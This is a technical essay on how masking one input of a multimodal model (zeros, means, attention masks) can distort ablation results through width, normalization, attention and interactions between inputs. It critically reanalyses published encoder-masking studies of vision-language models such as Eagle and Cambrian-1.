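A trained model takes inputs of a fixed width. If an image encoder supplies 1,024 numbers and a motion sensor 64, a layer that takes both has weights for 1,088 numbers and can't run on the sensor's 64 alone. An evaluator who masks the image representation must therefore replace its 1,024 numbers rather than remove them. The replacement passes through the same layers as a real input, and those layers may add to it, rescale it, or let it alter the inputs the evaluator meant to keep.

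If a large component really dominates the model, the large drop in performance from masking it is a correct result. But its size can also change how masking it affects the rest of the network, and then part of the drop is an artefact of the test.

### How width affects a joined vector

When a model joins two vectors end to end and passes the result through a layer, the calculation is the same as multiplying each vector by its own weights and adding the results:

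h = W1x1 + W2x2 + b

Here x1 is the component with 1,024 numbers, x2 is the one with 64, and b is the bias, a learned vector that the layer adds regardless of the input. Replacing x1 with zeros removes the first term and leaves the other two.

Suppose the numbers in both components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are independent random draws with mean 0 and the same variance v. Each entry of h is then a sum of 1,088 products plus a constant, and each product has variance v. The larger component contributes 1,024v to the variance of each entry and the smaller one contributes 64v, so the larger supplies 1,024 ÷ 1,088, or 94%, of the total.

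These assumptions are fairly realistic at the start of training, when a layer's weights are usually random draws from one distribution. Training can offset the difference in width. If the weights on x2 become four times as large as those on x1, the two components contribute equally. Later layers can also ignore most of the variation in h and use only the part that comes from x2. We therefore can't tell from width alone what a trained model relies on.

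Several papers warn that wide components dominate, without measuring the effect. *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data* (Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found seven that dealt with what it calls "imbalance in dimensionality". Some of the remedies in those studies have little to do with width. Focal loss, for example, makes training concentrate on examples that are hard to classify.

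Mollaysa, Moskalev and colleagues (2025) had a more extreme case in *BioLangFusion*. They predict properties of mRNA molecules, such as stability, from the representations of three existing models. The DNA model supplies 4,107 numbers at each position, the RNA model 640 and the protein model 320. Under the assumptions above, DNA would supply 81% of the variance of the joined vector. They warn that the widest representation "may dominate" and refer to a table, but the table only lists the three widths. To prevent this, they narrow the DNA representation with a small learned network before joining it to the others.

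They report no run without that step, so we can't tell whether DNA would have dominated. One variant projected all three representations to the same width and scored slightly worse than their main way of joining the vectors on four of five tasks. But it also gave up the position-by-position alignment of the three sequences, which may explain the difference. The single-model results are more informative. RNA alone gave better predictions than DNA alone on four of the five tasks, with less than a sixth as many numbers. Protein alone gave better predictions than DNA alone on three.

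Another way to handle unequal widths is to combine the components only after each has produced a prediction. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, used 24 measurements of timing in clinical interviews, such as how long a person takes to answer, alongside text and sound encoders that each supply 1,024 numbers. They trained a separate detector on each component and took a weighted average of the three probabilities, so width had no direct effect on the combination. The best weights were 0.7 for timing, 0.3 for text and 0 for sound. Because sound has zero weight, masking it can't change any answer, despite its 1,024 numbers. The weights are uncertain, however, because Kang and colleagues chose them on only 33 interviews.

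### When masking changes the inputs that stay

Many networks normalize their vectors, which means dividing each one by its typical size to keep the numbers in a steady range. A common version is

RMSNorm(h) = g × h ÷ √( average of the squared entries of h + ε )

where g is a learned scale for each entry and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average entry first and adds a learned bias at the end.

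If normalization follows fusion, the divisor depends on both components, so masking one of them rescales the other. In the example, leaving out the bias b and a common factor of √v, the divisor is:

- √1,088 = 33 with both components present
- √64 = 8 with zeros in place of x1
- √1,024 = 32 with zeros in place of x2

Masking the larger component therefore increases the contribution of the smaller one, x2, to about 4.1 times its usual size, while masking x2 changes the larger component's contribution by about 3%. The evaluator meant to leave x2 unchanged, but later layers receive the enlarged version, which could make the predictions worse or better. The larger component's score includes much more of this rescaling effect than the smaller one's.

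Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect inside language models. They removed attention heads, internal parts that each add a vector to a running total. The model normalizes this total before it predicts the next word. Removing a head usually makes the total shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of some models, where no other part can react, they derive

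change in score = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × original score + (S ÷ S′) × change in the head's contribution

where the score is the model's raw score for the correct word, and S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal. Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S ÷ S′ is only 1.02. Removing the head should cost 0.5, but the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalization has hidden more than half of the loss.

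Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, at the 2% of positions where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank at all of these positions when they replaced the head's output with zeros, at 98.75% when they replaced it with the average output, and at 90.66% when they replaced it with a random draw.

By one estimate, normalization may account for as much as 30% of the compensation that follows the removal of a head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the figure at 4.5% or less for the cases they checked in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. But they changed only one or two neurons at a time, which make up a small part of the total that the model normalizes. Zeroing a whole modality removes far more of that total, so their result offers little reassurance for evaluators who do this.

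One control is to record the divisors when the model runs on complete inputs and reuse them in the masked run. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* when they removed attention heads. In the example, this keeps x2 at its usual strength, but the normalized vector then has only about a quarter of its usual length, which may also be unlike what the later layers received in training. Neither masked run is clearly the right one, but a large difference between them means the measured drop depends heavily on normalization.

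### Before or after the projection

Masking a component with zeros can give the model different inputs depending on whether the evaluator applies the mask before or after the component's projection. If the projection is linear, Wx + b, masking before it passes the bias b to the rest of the model, while masking after it passes zeros.

| Replacement | What a linear projection passes on | What a nonlinear projection passes on |
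|---|---|---|
| Zeros, before the projection | The bias b | A constant that depends on the biases |
| Zeros, after it | Zeros | Zeros |
| Average input, before it | The average output | Usually something other than the average output |
| Average output, after it | The average output | The average output |
| Another example's value, before or after | That example's real output | That example's real output |

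With a nonlinear projection, the average output is not generally the same as the output for the average input. For example, if a projection turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and its input is −1 or +1 equally often, then the average input is 0, which gives an output of 0. But the outputs for −1 and +1 are 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

The methods in the first four rows of the table all replace the component with a constant, so they remove the same information. If replacing it with zeros before the projection lowers accuracy by 12 points and doing so after the projection lowers it by 5, the extra 7 points are what Li and Janson call spoofing. Replacing the component with a random draw gives the same result before or after the projection, as long as the projection handles that component alone.

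Some projections contain a normalization layer, which can amplify a mask that was meant to be weak. For example, if an evaluator replaces a representation with noise whose entries are about 0.01 in size, RMSNorm divides the noise by that size and makes it as strong as a real input.

Masking on either side of the projection tests only the information that gets through it. A linear projection from 1,024 numbers to 64 ignores at least 960 of the input's 1,024 dimensions, so two inputs that differ only along those dimensions give the same output. If the encoder's information about a tumour lies there, masking the component will cause no drop in performance, even though the encoder detected the tumour. A low score therefore applies to the projected representation and doesn't show that the encoder missed the information.

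To find out where the information went, one can train a small classifier on the vectors before the projection and another on the vectors after it. If only the first succeeds, the projection has probably lost the information or put it in a form that a small classifier can't use. If both succeed, the information reached the rest of the model, which made little use of it.

### Vectors of unequal length

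Width is only one reason a component may be large. Normalization depends on a vector's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A vector of 1,024 entries with unit variance has a length of about 32, but a narrower vector with bigger entries can be just as long.

In vision-language models, image and text representations usually have the same width by the time they meet, yet their lengths differ greatly. These models break their input into tokens, each with its own vector: a token is a word or part of a word in the text, or roughly a patch of the image. *LatentLens* (2026) reports longer vectors for image tokens than for text tokens in every model it covers, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average lengths on both sides of the projection. (This is Bozhou Li, not Janson's co-author.)

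| Model | Image token before projection | Image token after projection | Text token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| KimiVL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 |

Three of the projections shorten the image vectors considerably and one lengthens them, but none makes them the same length as the text vectors. This affects any comparison that uses added noise. In LLaVA-v1.5, noise of length 1 is about as long as a text token but only a fortieth as long as an image token, so adding the same noise to both would make the model look much more sensitive to text.

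The difference in length may also affect how the model processes the image. Each layer of these models normalizes a copy of every token, computes an update from the copies, and adds the update to the original token. An update of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. An update of length 1 at right angles to the token turns a LLaVA-v1.5 text token by about 43° and an image token by about 1.4°. Li and colleagues argue that this slows the image tokens' adaptation to the text and makes it harder for the model to match words with parts of the image.

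In all four models tested, image tokens changed more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens, with the largest gaps in LLaVA and Qwen, where image and text vectors differ most in length. But in a fifth model, Ovis 2.5, image vectors have a length of 64 and text vectors 1.38, yet the two change at nearly the same rate. A large difference in length is therefore a reason to check for a problem, but it doesn't establish one.

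### Masked tokens still receive attention

Sequence length matters too. An image divided into a grid of 24 × 24 patches may become 576 tokens, while the accompanying question has perhaps 64. Transformers combine tokens through attention, which gives each token a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(si) ÷ ( exp(s1) + exp(s2) + … + exp(sn) )

The output is an average of the tokens' contents, using these weights. A token of all zeros normally scores 0, because its score comes from multiplying its numbers by other numbers. But exp(0) is 1, so the token still receives weight.

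Suppose an evaluator replaces the 576 image tokens with zeros, so each scores 0, and each of the 64 text tokens scores 2. The image tokens add 576 × e⁰ = 576 to the softmax denominator, and the text tokens add 64 × e² ≈ 473. The image tokens get 576 ÷ 1,049, or 55%, of the weight. Since they have no content, the output is only 45% as strong as it would be if the text had all the weight.

This calculation describes a single attention step in the first layer. It assumes that biases and position markers leave the zeros unchanged, and that the text tokens all have the same score. If that score were 5 instead of 2, the blank tokens would take only about 6% of the attention. After the first layer, the masked positions no longer hold zeros, because each layer adds its output to them, and that output can include information from the text.

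The effect is most misleading in a model that has learned to ignore its images. Suppose the real image tokens score −3, so the model gives them little weight.

| Image tokens | Score | Weight on image | Weight on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −3 | 6% | 94% |
| Replaced with zeros | 0 | 55% | 45% |
| Removed with an attention mask | −∞ | 0% | 100% |

Replacing the image with zeros would halve the text's share. Accuracy could then fall because the mask had interfered with the text, and the model would appear to rely on its images even though they had contributed almost nothing.

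An attention mask avoids this by setting the scores of the chosen tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The text's share then rises from 94% to 100%, a much smaller disturbance. The evaluator has to apply the mask in every layer, which requires access to the model's internals. A model that has always received an image may also perform badly without one because such input is out of distribution.

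In *Everything at Once*, Shvetsova, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a video-search model that avoids most of these difficulties. It has separate projection and normalization layers for text, video and sound, and uses attention masks to hide the padding that brings sequences to equal length. They trained it on each modality alone and on every pair, so the sound can be left out of a pair without a placeholder, and the model has already trained on the kind of input that remains. The model scales the final vectors of two modalities to the same length before adding them. Like training with masks, this design doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

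### Do long sequences dominate in practice?

Yu, Min and colleagues (2026) argue in *MM-Spectrum* that long sequences can dominate a model's training as well as its attention. They study models that predict a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), infrared and mass spectra. A standard model that joined all three sequences got 44.29% of structures right on its first attempt, while one that received only NMR got 69.83%.

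Yu and colleagues' heuristic explanation is that each modality's influence on training grows with its number of tokens multiplied by the average training signal per token. Infrared sequences are very long but hold little information per token, so they could outweigh the shorter, more informative NMR sequences. Yu and colleagues don't measure how much attention each modality received.

Their results only partly fit the argument. Adding infrared to NMR lowered accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, but adding mass spectrometry lowered it by 10.7, although infrared is the modality they single out as extremely long. They also tried three published methods for balancing the influence of modalities during training, and the best raised accuracy only from 44.29% to 46.78%. Their new system reached 76.04% with all three measurements. But it has specialized subnetworks, labels that identify each modality,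 and about four times as many weights in total, so its success doesn't show that token counts were the cause.

After training the standard model, they also masked one whole modality at a time by replacing it with zeros. Their results for models trained on only two modalities let readers compare masking with retraining.

| Measurement left out | Masked in the finished model | Left out of training |
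|---|---|---|
| None | 44.29% | 44.29% |
| Mass spectrometry | 25.71% | 64.88% |
| Infrared | 31.52% | 59.15% |
| NMR | 18.65% | 31.22% |

Masking NMR, which the paper describes as the shorter and denser sequence, caused the largest drop in accuracy, so the model did not rely on its inputs in order of length. The middle rows show that missing information may explain little of a drop. With mass spectrometry masked, the finished model got 25.71% right, but NMR and infrared together contain enough information to get 64.88% right. The finished model depended on mass spectrometry, or the zeros disrupted its predictions, or both. In the new system, masking mass spectrometry lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points instead of 18.6. The molecules and measurements were the same, so the difference comes from the model.

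### Controls for size

Projecting all components to the same width and training a new model on them removes the wide component's advantage at the start of training. This tests whether width affected what the original model learned but, like any retraining, doesn't correct that model's score. The projections may also discard information.

Matching vector lengths has the same limitation. Li and colleagues added a normalization layer that gave image tokens the average length of text tokens, then retrained a model based on Llama-3.2-3B. Its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. The largest gain, 8 points, was on MMLU, a set of exam questions without images, so the change did more than help the model use its images. With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, the same layer lowered scores on two image benchmarks until the researchers also adjusted the training signal.

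A more direct check on the mask is to train a model with an extra component of pure noise, with the same width and length as x1, and then replace the noise with zeros. Noise holds no information about new cases, so any consistent drop in performance must be a side effect of the mask. The check may understate the problem, because training tends to reduce the weights on a useless component, so masking it disturbs the network less than masking a real one.

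Without retraining, an evaluator can compare blocks of equal size. Suppose masking all of x1 lowers performance by 32 points, masking x2, which has 64 numbers, lowers it by 2 points, and masking one of x1's sixteen blocks of 64 numbers lowers it by 0.5 points on average. As a whole, x1 matters sixteen times as much as x2, but a typical block of x1 matters only a quarter as much as x2. The sixteen blocks' separate drops add up to only 8 points, perhaps because the other fifteen blocks can largely make up for the loss of one. For the same reason, dividing a component's drop by its width is the wrong way to correct for size. It would give x1 a score of 2 points per 64 numbers, the same as x2, even though there may be no block of that size in x1 whose masking causes a 2-point drop.

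Masking equal numbers of entries doesn't guarantee equally strong interventions. Ahmad and colleagues quantify this for a single neuron, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. On their scale, +1 is the neuron's output for the original statement, −1 is its output for the paired statement, and 0 is the midpoint between them. If the raw outputs are +1 and −1, replacing the neuron's output with zero puts it at the midpoint, which removes the signal. If the raw outputs are 3 and 1, the same replacement puts it at −2 on the scale, past the paired statement's value, which more than reverses the signal.

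Gong and colleagues matched their controls by effect as well as by size. They were testing a method for finding the attention heads that take over when three important heads fail. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the original three in their position in the network and in how much their removal damaged performance and changed the output. The method scored about 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads when the original three were removed and 0.40 when the matched sets were removed, where 0.5 is chance, so the strength of the intervention alone could not explain the result. An evaluator could do the same for inputs by comparing a component with random sets of numbers whose removal changes the fused vector by the same amount.

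For a finished model, the easiest control is to replace zeros with the same component from other examples. The replacement has a normal length, passes through the projection like any real input, and fills the sequence with tokens that have ordinary content. It can still mislead the model about the case, and it doesn't always leave normalization unchanged. In the joined-vector example, x1 contributes a length of 32 and x2 a length of 8. If the two contributions pointed in the same direction, their total length would be 40. Replacing x1 with a random draw would usually make their directions unrelated and reduce the total to about 33, so normalization would make x2 about 1.2 times its usual strength. Replacing x1 with zeros would make x2 five times its usual strength. Recording the length of the fused vector in both runs shows how large this effect is, without further predictions.

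## What happens when inputs overlap or work only together?

Masking one input at a time shows what that input adds when the model still has all the others. If another input carries the same information, accuracy may hardly change, even though masking both would ruin it. If the answer requires two inputs together, masking either one removes the benefit of both, so each appears to account for the whole benefit.

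### Overlapping inputs

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, and chooses between two equally common answers. An evaluator scores the model with each combination of A and B in place.

| Components in place | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| A alone | 78% |
| B alone | 76% |
| Both | 80% |

Masking A leaves only B and lowers accuracy by 80 − 76 = 4 points. Masking B lowers it by 80 − 78 = 2 points. Masking both lowers it by 30 points, five times the sum of the single drops. The model depends heavily on having at least one of the two inputs, but someone who saw only the single drops might conclude that it barely uses either. Researchers call this overlap "redundancy". It can be useful, for example when a robot's cameras back each other up.

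For example, suppose a model's two inputs, a and b, are copies of one signal, which is always +1 or −1. The model answers "yes" when 0.5a + 0.5b is above zero, "no" when it is below zero, and guesses when it is exactly zero. Replacing a with zero halves the sum but keeps its sign, so every answer stays right. Replacing both with zero makes the model guess every time. Replacing only a, but with +1 or −1 at random, gives it the opposite sign from b half the time. The sum is then zero and the model has to guess, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. How redundant the pair looks therefore depends on the replacement value.

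When two inputs overlap in the data, a trained model may still rely on only one of them. A model that answers "yes" whenever a is positive does equally well on the same data, but masking a lowers its score by 50 points, while masking b has no effect. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) treats redundancy as a property of the data, which exists before anyone trains a model.

### Inputs that work only together

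The standard example of the opposite case is exclusive-or, where the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of A and B is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing only A or only B leaves the answer at fifty-fifty. A model that has learned the rule scores 100% with both A and B, and 50% with only one or neither. Masking A, masking B, and masking both each lower accuracy by 50 points, so the two single drops add up to twice the drop from masking both.

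Researchers call this combined effect synergy, and *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) uses artificial data built on exclusive-or to test methods for detecting it. Something similar happens with real data in the sentence-pair task that Hu and colleagues studied, where the answer depends on how two sentences relate. For a model that combines the sentences at every layer, shuffling the first sentence removed 47.7% of its accuracy and shuffling the second removed 61.0%. These losses add up to 108.7%, so they can't be shares of one total.

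To detect either problem, an evaluator can mask both components and compare the result with the single drops:

interaction = V(A, B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither)

where V is the accuracy with only the listed components in place. The interaction equals the sum of the single drops minus the joint drop. It is 6 − 30 = −24 points in the overlap example and 100 − 50 = +50 in exclusive-or. Hu and colleagues call it the cooperation score. It was 51% of full accuracy for the model above, and 10.6% for a model that processes the two sentences separately and joins them only at the end. That second model was also less accurate, at 69.8% against 84.9%.

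An interaction of zero is ambiguous, because redundancy on some items can cancel synergy on others. Suppose either component alone is enough to answer half of the test items, while the other half require both because the answer is their exclusive-or. Accuracy is then 100% with both components, 75% with either one and 50% with neither. Masking each component alone lowers accuracy by 25 points, and these two drops add up to the 50-point drop from masking both, as they would if the components contributed independently.

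### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players, offers a way to divide the joint drop. For component i it is

φi = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ V(S and i) − V(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other components, including the empty one. |S| is the number of components in S, and n is the total number. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore component i's contribution when the evaluator restores the components one by one, averaged over every possible order.

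Two components can be added in only two orders. In the overlap example, A adds 78 − 50 = 28 points if it comes first and 80 − 76 = 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (28 + 4) ÷ 2 = 16. B adds 26 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 14. The two values add up to the 30-point joint drop. Hu and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a total in which the shares always add up to that total, equal contributors get equal shares, and two other fairness conditions are met.

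But the average hides why a component received its share. Three very different models can have the same Shapley values:

| | A alone | B alone | Single drops, A and B | Interaction | Shapley values, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 78% | 76% | 4 and 2 | −24 | 16 and 14 |
| Independent | 66% | 64% | 16 and 14 | 0 | 16 and 14 |
| Needed together | 52% | 50% | 30 and 28 | +28 | 16 and 14 |

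All three models score 50% with neither component and 80% with both. If A's sensor fails, the first model's accuracy falls to 76% and the third's to 50%. The Shapley values don't show this difference because, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value splits every interaction evenly among the components involved, whether it comes from synergy or redundancy. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that the interaction itself is only the difference between synergy and redundancy.

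An input can also get a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and x3 influences the outcome, with independent noise added at each step. Once x3 is known, x1 doesn't improve the prediction. But suppose V is the variance explained by the best predictor for each subset, and x1 and each noise term have variance 1. Then x1 gets 1/3 out of a total of 3, because it helps when x2 and x3 are both missing. This calculation uses a different predictor for each subset. Masking the inputs of a single trained model that uses only x3 would give x1 a Shapley value of zero.

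Scoring every subset of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, so five components need 32 runs, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. Evaluators can sample random orders of the components instead, but this adds noise. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) used InterSHAP, a score for the share of a model's output that comes from interactions, and found it too noisy to compare methods on small test sets of 686 and 138 items. The version of InterSHAP that *MSCR* (2026) describes averages each interaction over the test items and then drops its sign, so redundancy and synergy can produce the same score.

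An alternative that needs fewer runs is to report the drop when each component alone is masked and the gain when it alone is present. For A, these are 4 and 28 points in the overlapping model, and 30 and 2 points in the model that needs both. This method takes 2n + 2 runs for n components, or 12 for five. Masking every pair as well takes another 10 runs and helps to show which component backs up which. However, the runs with most components masked are the least reliable, and Shapley values give them as much weight as the runs with few masked.

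### Masking every combination of image encoders

In a study presented at ICLR 2026, Wang and colleagues masked every combination of encoders in eight vision-language models with two to five encoders each. They replaced each masked encoder's output with an array of zeros of the same shape. They scored the models on 15 benchmarks in four categories: general questions about pictures, questions that need outside knowledge, text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects and judging distances. The overall scores below are averages of the four categories.

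One of the models, Eagle-X5 7B, has five encoders: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; SAM, built to outline objects; Pix2Struct, trained on screenshots; EVA-02; and ConvNeXt. It scored 64.9 with all five, 64.7 without SAM, 64.2 without SAM and CLIP, 62.5 with only EVA-02 and ConvNeXt, 46.5 with only EVA-02, and 32.5 with no encoder.

Wang and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation. Their results for Cambrian-1 8B, a model with four encoders, show that the description fits a careful choice of encoders better than an arbitrary one.

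| Encoders masked | Best choice | Average | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| 1 | 65.3 | 59.1 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 41.4 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Masking two encoders slightly improves the model's score with the best choice of pair, but lowers it by 10 points on average and by 19 with the worst choice. Picking the pair to mask after seeing the scores also favors pairs that did well on those benchmarks by chance.

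The five encoders in Eagle-X5 overlap considerably. The drops from masking each one alone add up to about 16.5 points, but masking all five together lowers the score by 32.5 points. The overlap is clearest in the category for reading text and charts. Masking Pix2Struct alone lowers the score there by only 2.8 points, from 66.6 to 63.8, so the encoder seems to contribute little. But when ConvNeXt is already masked, masking Pix2Struct as well lowers the score by 29.9 points, from 46.4 to 16.5.

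Even the ranking of the encoders depends on which others are masked. Masking only EVA-02 lowers the overall score by 7.9 points, the most of any encoder, while masking only ConvNeXt lowers it by 6.5. But when all encoders except one are masked, the model scores 50.0 with ConvNeXt and 46.5 with EVA-02.

### What the information gap measures

To summarize the single drops, Wang and colleagues use the conditional utilization rate, which is the drop as a share of full accuracy. They then define the information gap:

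information gap = highest rate among the encoders − lowest rate among the encoders

The largest gap is 92.89%, for text and charts in Eagle-X4 8B Plus, a model with four encoders. The paper also mistakenly gives 92.89% as EVA-02's utilization rate in that category. Masking EVA-02 lowers the score from 71.92 to 5.17, a rate of 92.8%. Masking CLIP raises the score by 0.05 points, a rate of about −0.07%, and the difference between the two rates is 92.89%.

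The gap measures only imbalance, although Wang and colleagues treat a large gap as a sign of redundancy. Two identical encoders that can each replace the other would both have a rate of zero, so there would be no gap. Two encoders in an exclusive-or task would also have no gap, because each would have a rate of 50%. DeepSeek-VL 7B is close to this second case. Masking either of its two encoders roughly halves its score on text and charts, from 54.0 to about 27.7, and the gap is 0.5%. The two separate drops add up to 52.6 points, more than the 47.2-point drop from masking both encoders together, so there is no sign of net redundancy.

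The gap can also be large because the full score is very low. I-MoF 13B has a gap of 80.9% on text and charts, but its full score there is only 4.3, and masking its more important encoder lowers that score by 3.5 points.

Among the three Cambrian-1 models, the overall gap rises from 22.4% at 3 billion weights to 27.8% at 13 billion, and Wang and colleagues infer that larger language models have more redundancy. Besides the problem with the gap itself, the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the 8B and 13B models are built on different language models, Llama 3 and Vicuna.

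### Missing information or a reaction to zeros?

EVA-02's extreme rate in Eagle-X4 comes partly from the masking itself. The model did worse with only EVA-02 masked than with every encoder masked, even though the three remaining encoders can't contain less information than none.

| Eagle-X4 8B Plus | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All encoders in place | 66.5 | 61.9 | 71.9 | 70.6 |
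| Only EVA-02 masked | 11.0 | 27.0 | 5.2 | 35.1 |
| All four masked | 25.6 | 44.5 | 5.3 | 40.0 |

Overall, masking EVA-02 lowers performance by 48.2 points, while masking all four encoders lowers it by 38.9. Lost information therefore can't explain at least 9.3 points of the EVA-02 drop. The model depends on EVA-02 in the sense that it fails without the encoder's usual output, but part of the failure comes from how it handles the other three encoders' outputs next to a block of zeros. Eagle sends all the encoders' outputs through one shared projection, which is a likely place for this to happen.

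Wang and colleagues tried one other replacement value, on four benchmarks with this same model. Instead of zeros, they used the element-wise mean of the encoder's features. With three of the four encoders masked and only EVA-02 left, the results were:

| Benchmark | Full model | Zeros | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general) | 71.4 | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| MMVP (vision-centric) | 71.0 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
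| ScienceQA (knowledge) | 80.2 | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 66.3 | 10.7 | 66.0 |

On TextVQA, the choice of replacement changes the result by 55 points. With zeros, the model seems to need a second encoder to read text, but with the mean, EVA-02 is enough. Wang and colleagues call zeros the "more stringent" test, but if both replacements remove the same information, most of the drop under zeros is a reaction to the zeros themselves. They don't specify whether they averaged over many images or only the image in question. A mean over one image would preserve some information about it, though probably not much of its text. The comparison also never masks EVA-02 itself, so the 92.8% figure was measured only with zeros.

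The opposite puzzle arises with SigLIP, an encoder in Cambrian-1 8B. Masking it raises the score on vision-centric tasks from 56.65 to 65.80, a rate of −16%. Wang and colleagues conclude that SigLIP is detrimental. Their appendix lets readers check SigLIP's effect with every combination of the other three encoders, including DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

| Other encoders in place | Without SigLIP | With SigLIP | Change |
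|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.83 | 47.38 | +11.55 |
| CLIP | 49.39 | 56.95 | +7.56 |
| DINOv2 | 38.30 | 55.16 | +16.86 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.93 | 63.24 | +7.31 |
| CLIP, DINOv2 | 57.53 | 55.84 | −1.69 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 55.61 | 57.43 | +1.82 |
| DINOv2, ConvNeXt | 50.31 | 53.47 | +3.16 |
| All three | 65.80 | 56.65 | −9.15 |

SigLIP helps in six of the eight settings, and its Shapley value is +3.5 points. The −16% comes from the last row alone. The table has other swings of about the same size. Adding DINOv2 to CLIP and ConvNeXt raises the score by 10.2 points, but adding it to SigLIP and ConvNeXt lowers the score by 9.8. Such jumps are hard to explain by the quality of any one encoder.

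The score of the full model may also be too low. *Cambrian-1* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports results that average about 62.6 on the same three vision-centric benchmarks, 6 points above the score that Wang and colleagues measured. Relative to 62.6, a masked score of 65.80 would mean a rate of −5%. The paper also reports results for separate models, each trained on one of many encoders. SigLIP ranked first on vision-centric tasks among the encoders trained with captions.

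The negative score means that the model did better with zeros than with SigLIP's real features in this evaluation, with the other three encoders in place, but it doesn't establish that SigLIP is a harmful encoder. Unfamiliar zeros usually lower a score, but here they could have shifted the model toward answers that happened to suit these benchmarks. Repeating the test with a mean or a random draw instead of zeros would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues did neither for Cambrian-1.

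### Masked models and models trained with fewer encoders

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Eagle-X5 with fewer encoders and compared their overall scores with those of the masked five-encoder model.

| Encoders kept | Masked | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt, Pix2Struct, CLIP | 64.69 | 62.06 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt | 62.48 | 60.95 |
| EVA-02 | 46.45 | 51.57 |

This table shows where two summary figures come from, which the paper sometimes mixes up. The masked pair, with three encoders masked and two kept, retains 96% of the full model's 64.93, while the trained pair retains 94%. The introduction wrongly attributes the 96% to masking two encoders, which retains 99%. The 34% reduction in training time applies to the trained pair, although one passage sets it beside the 96%.

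Training should let the models adapt to having fewer encoders, so it is surprising that the trained models do worse with four and two. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra encoders helped the full model learn more, but differences between training runs could also be responsible. In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained Eagle-X5 with all 31 possible sets of encoders, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their five-encoder model scored 62.54, and their version without SAM scored 62.22. If training with SAM makes so little difference, it probably doesn't explain the 2.6-point gap in the first row.

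On text and charts, the two studies together show how much of the drop under masking comes from missing information.

| Encoders kept | Masked, Wang and colleagues | Retrained, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 66.60 | 66.97 |
| All but Pix2Struct | 63.80 | 65.90 |
| All but ConvNeXt | 46.44 | 61.00 |
| All but Pix2Struct and ConvNeXt | 16.53 | 54.10 |
| ConvNeXt alone | 44.18 | 66.27 |
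| EVA-02 alone | 10.68 | 51.99 |

EVA-02 alone supplies enough information for a score of about 52, but the five-encoder model scores 11 when its other four encoders are zeroed. Most of that gap comes from the finished model's learned reliance on the other encoders, or from the effect of the zeros themselves. Pix2Struct and ConvNeXt still overlap after retraining, though much less. Retraining without Pix2Struct lowers the score by 1.1 points, without ConvNeXt by 6.0, and without both by 12.9, compared with 50.1 when both are masked.

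Ding and colleagues also found that EVA-02 ranks first overall and ConvNeXt second when encoders are masked, but ConvNeXt ranks first when encoders are left out of training. Leaving out ConvNeXt lowered the score by 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 for EVA-02. The best pair was ConvNeXt and CLIP, which scored 62.28, even though EVA-02 scores higher than CLIP when each is the only encoder. ConvNeXt and EVA-02 together scored 61.77. Each combination was trained only once, so the half-point difference between the pairs could be chance.

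## Is an input the model relies on the same as a useful one?

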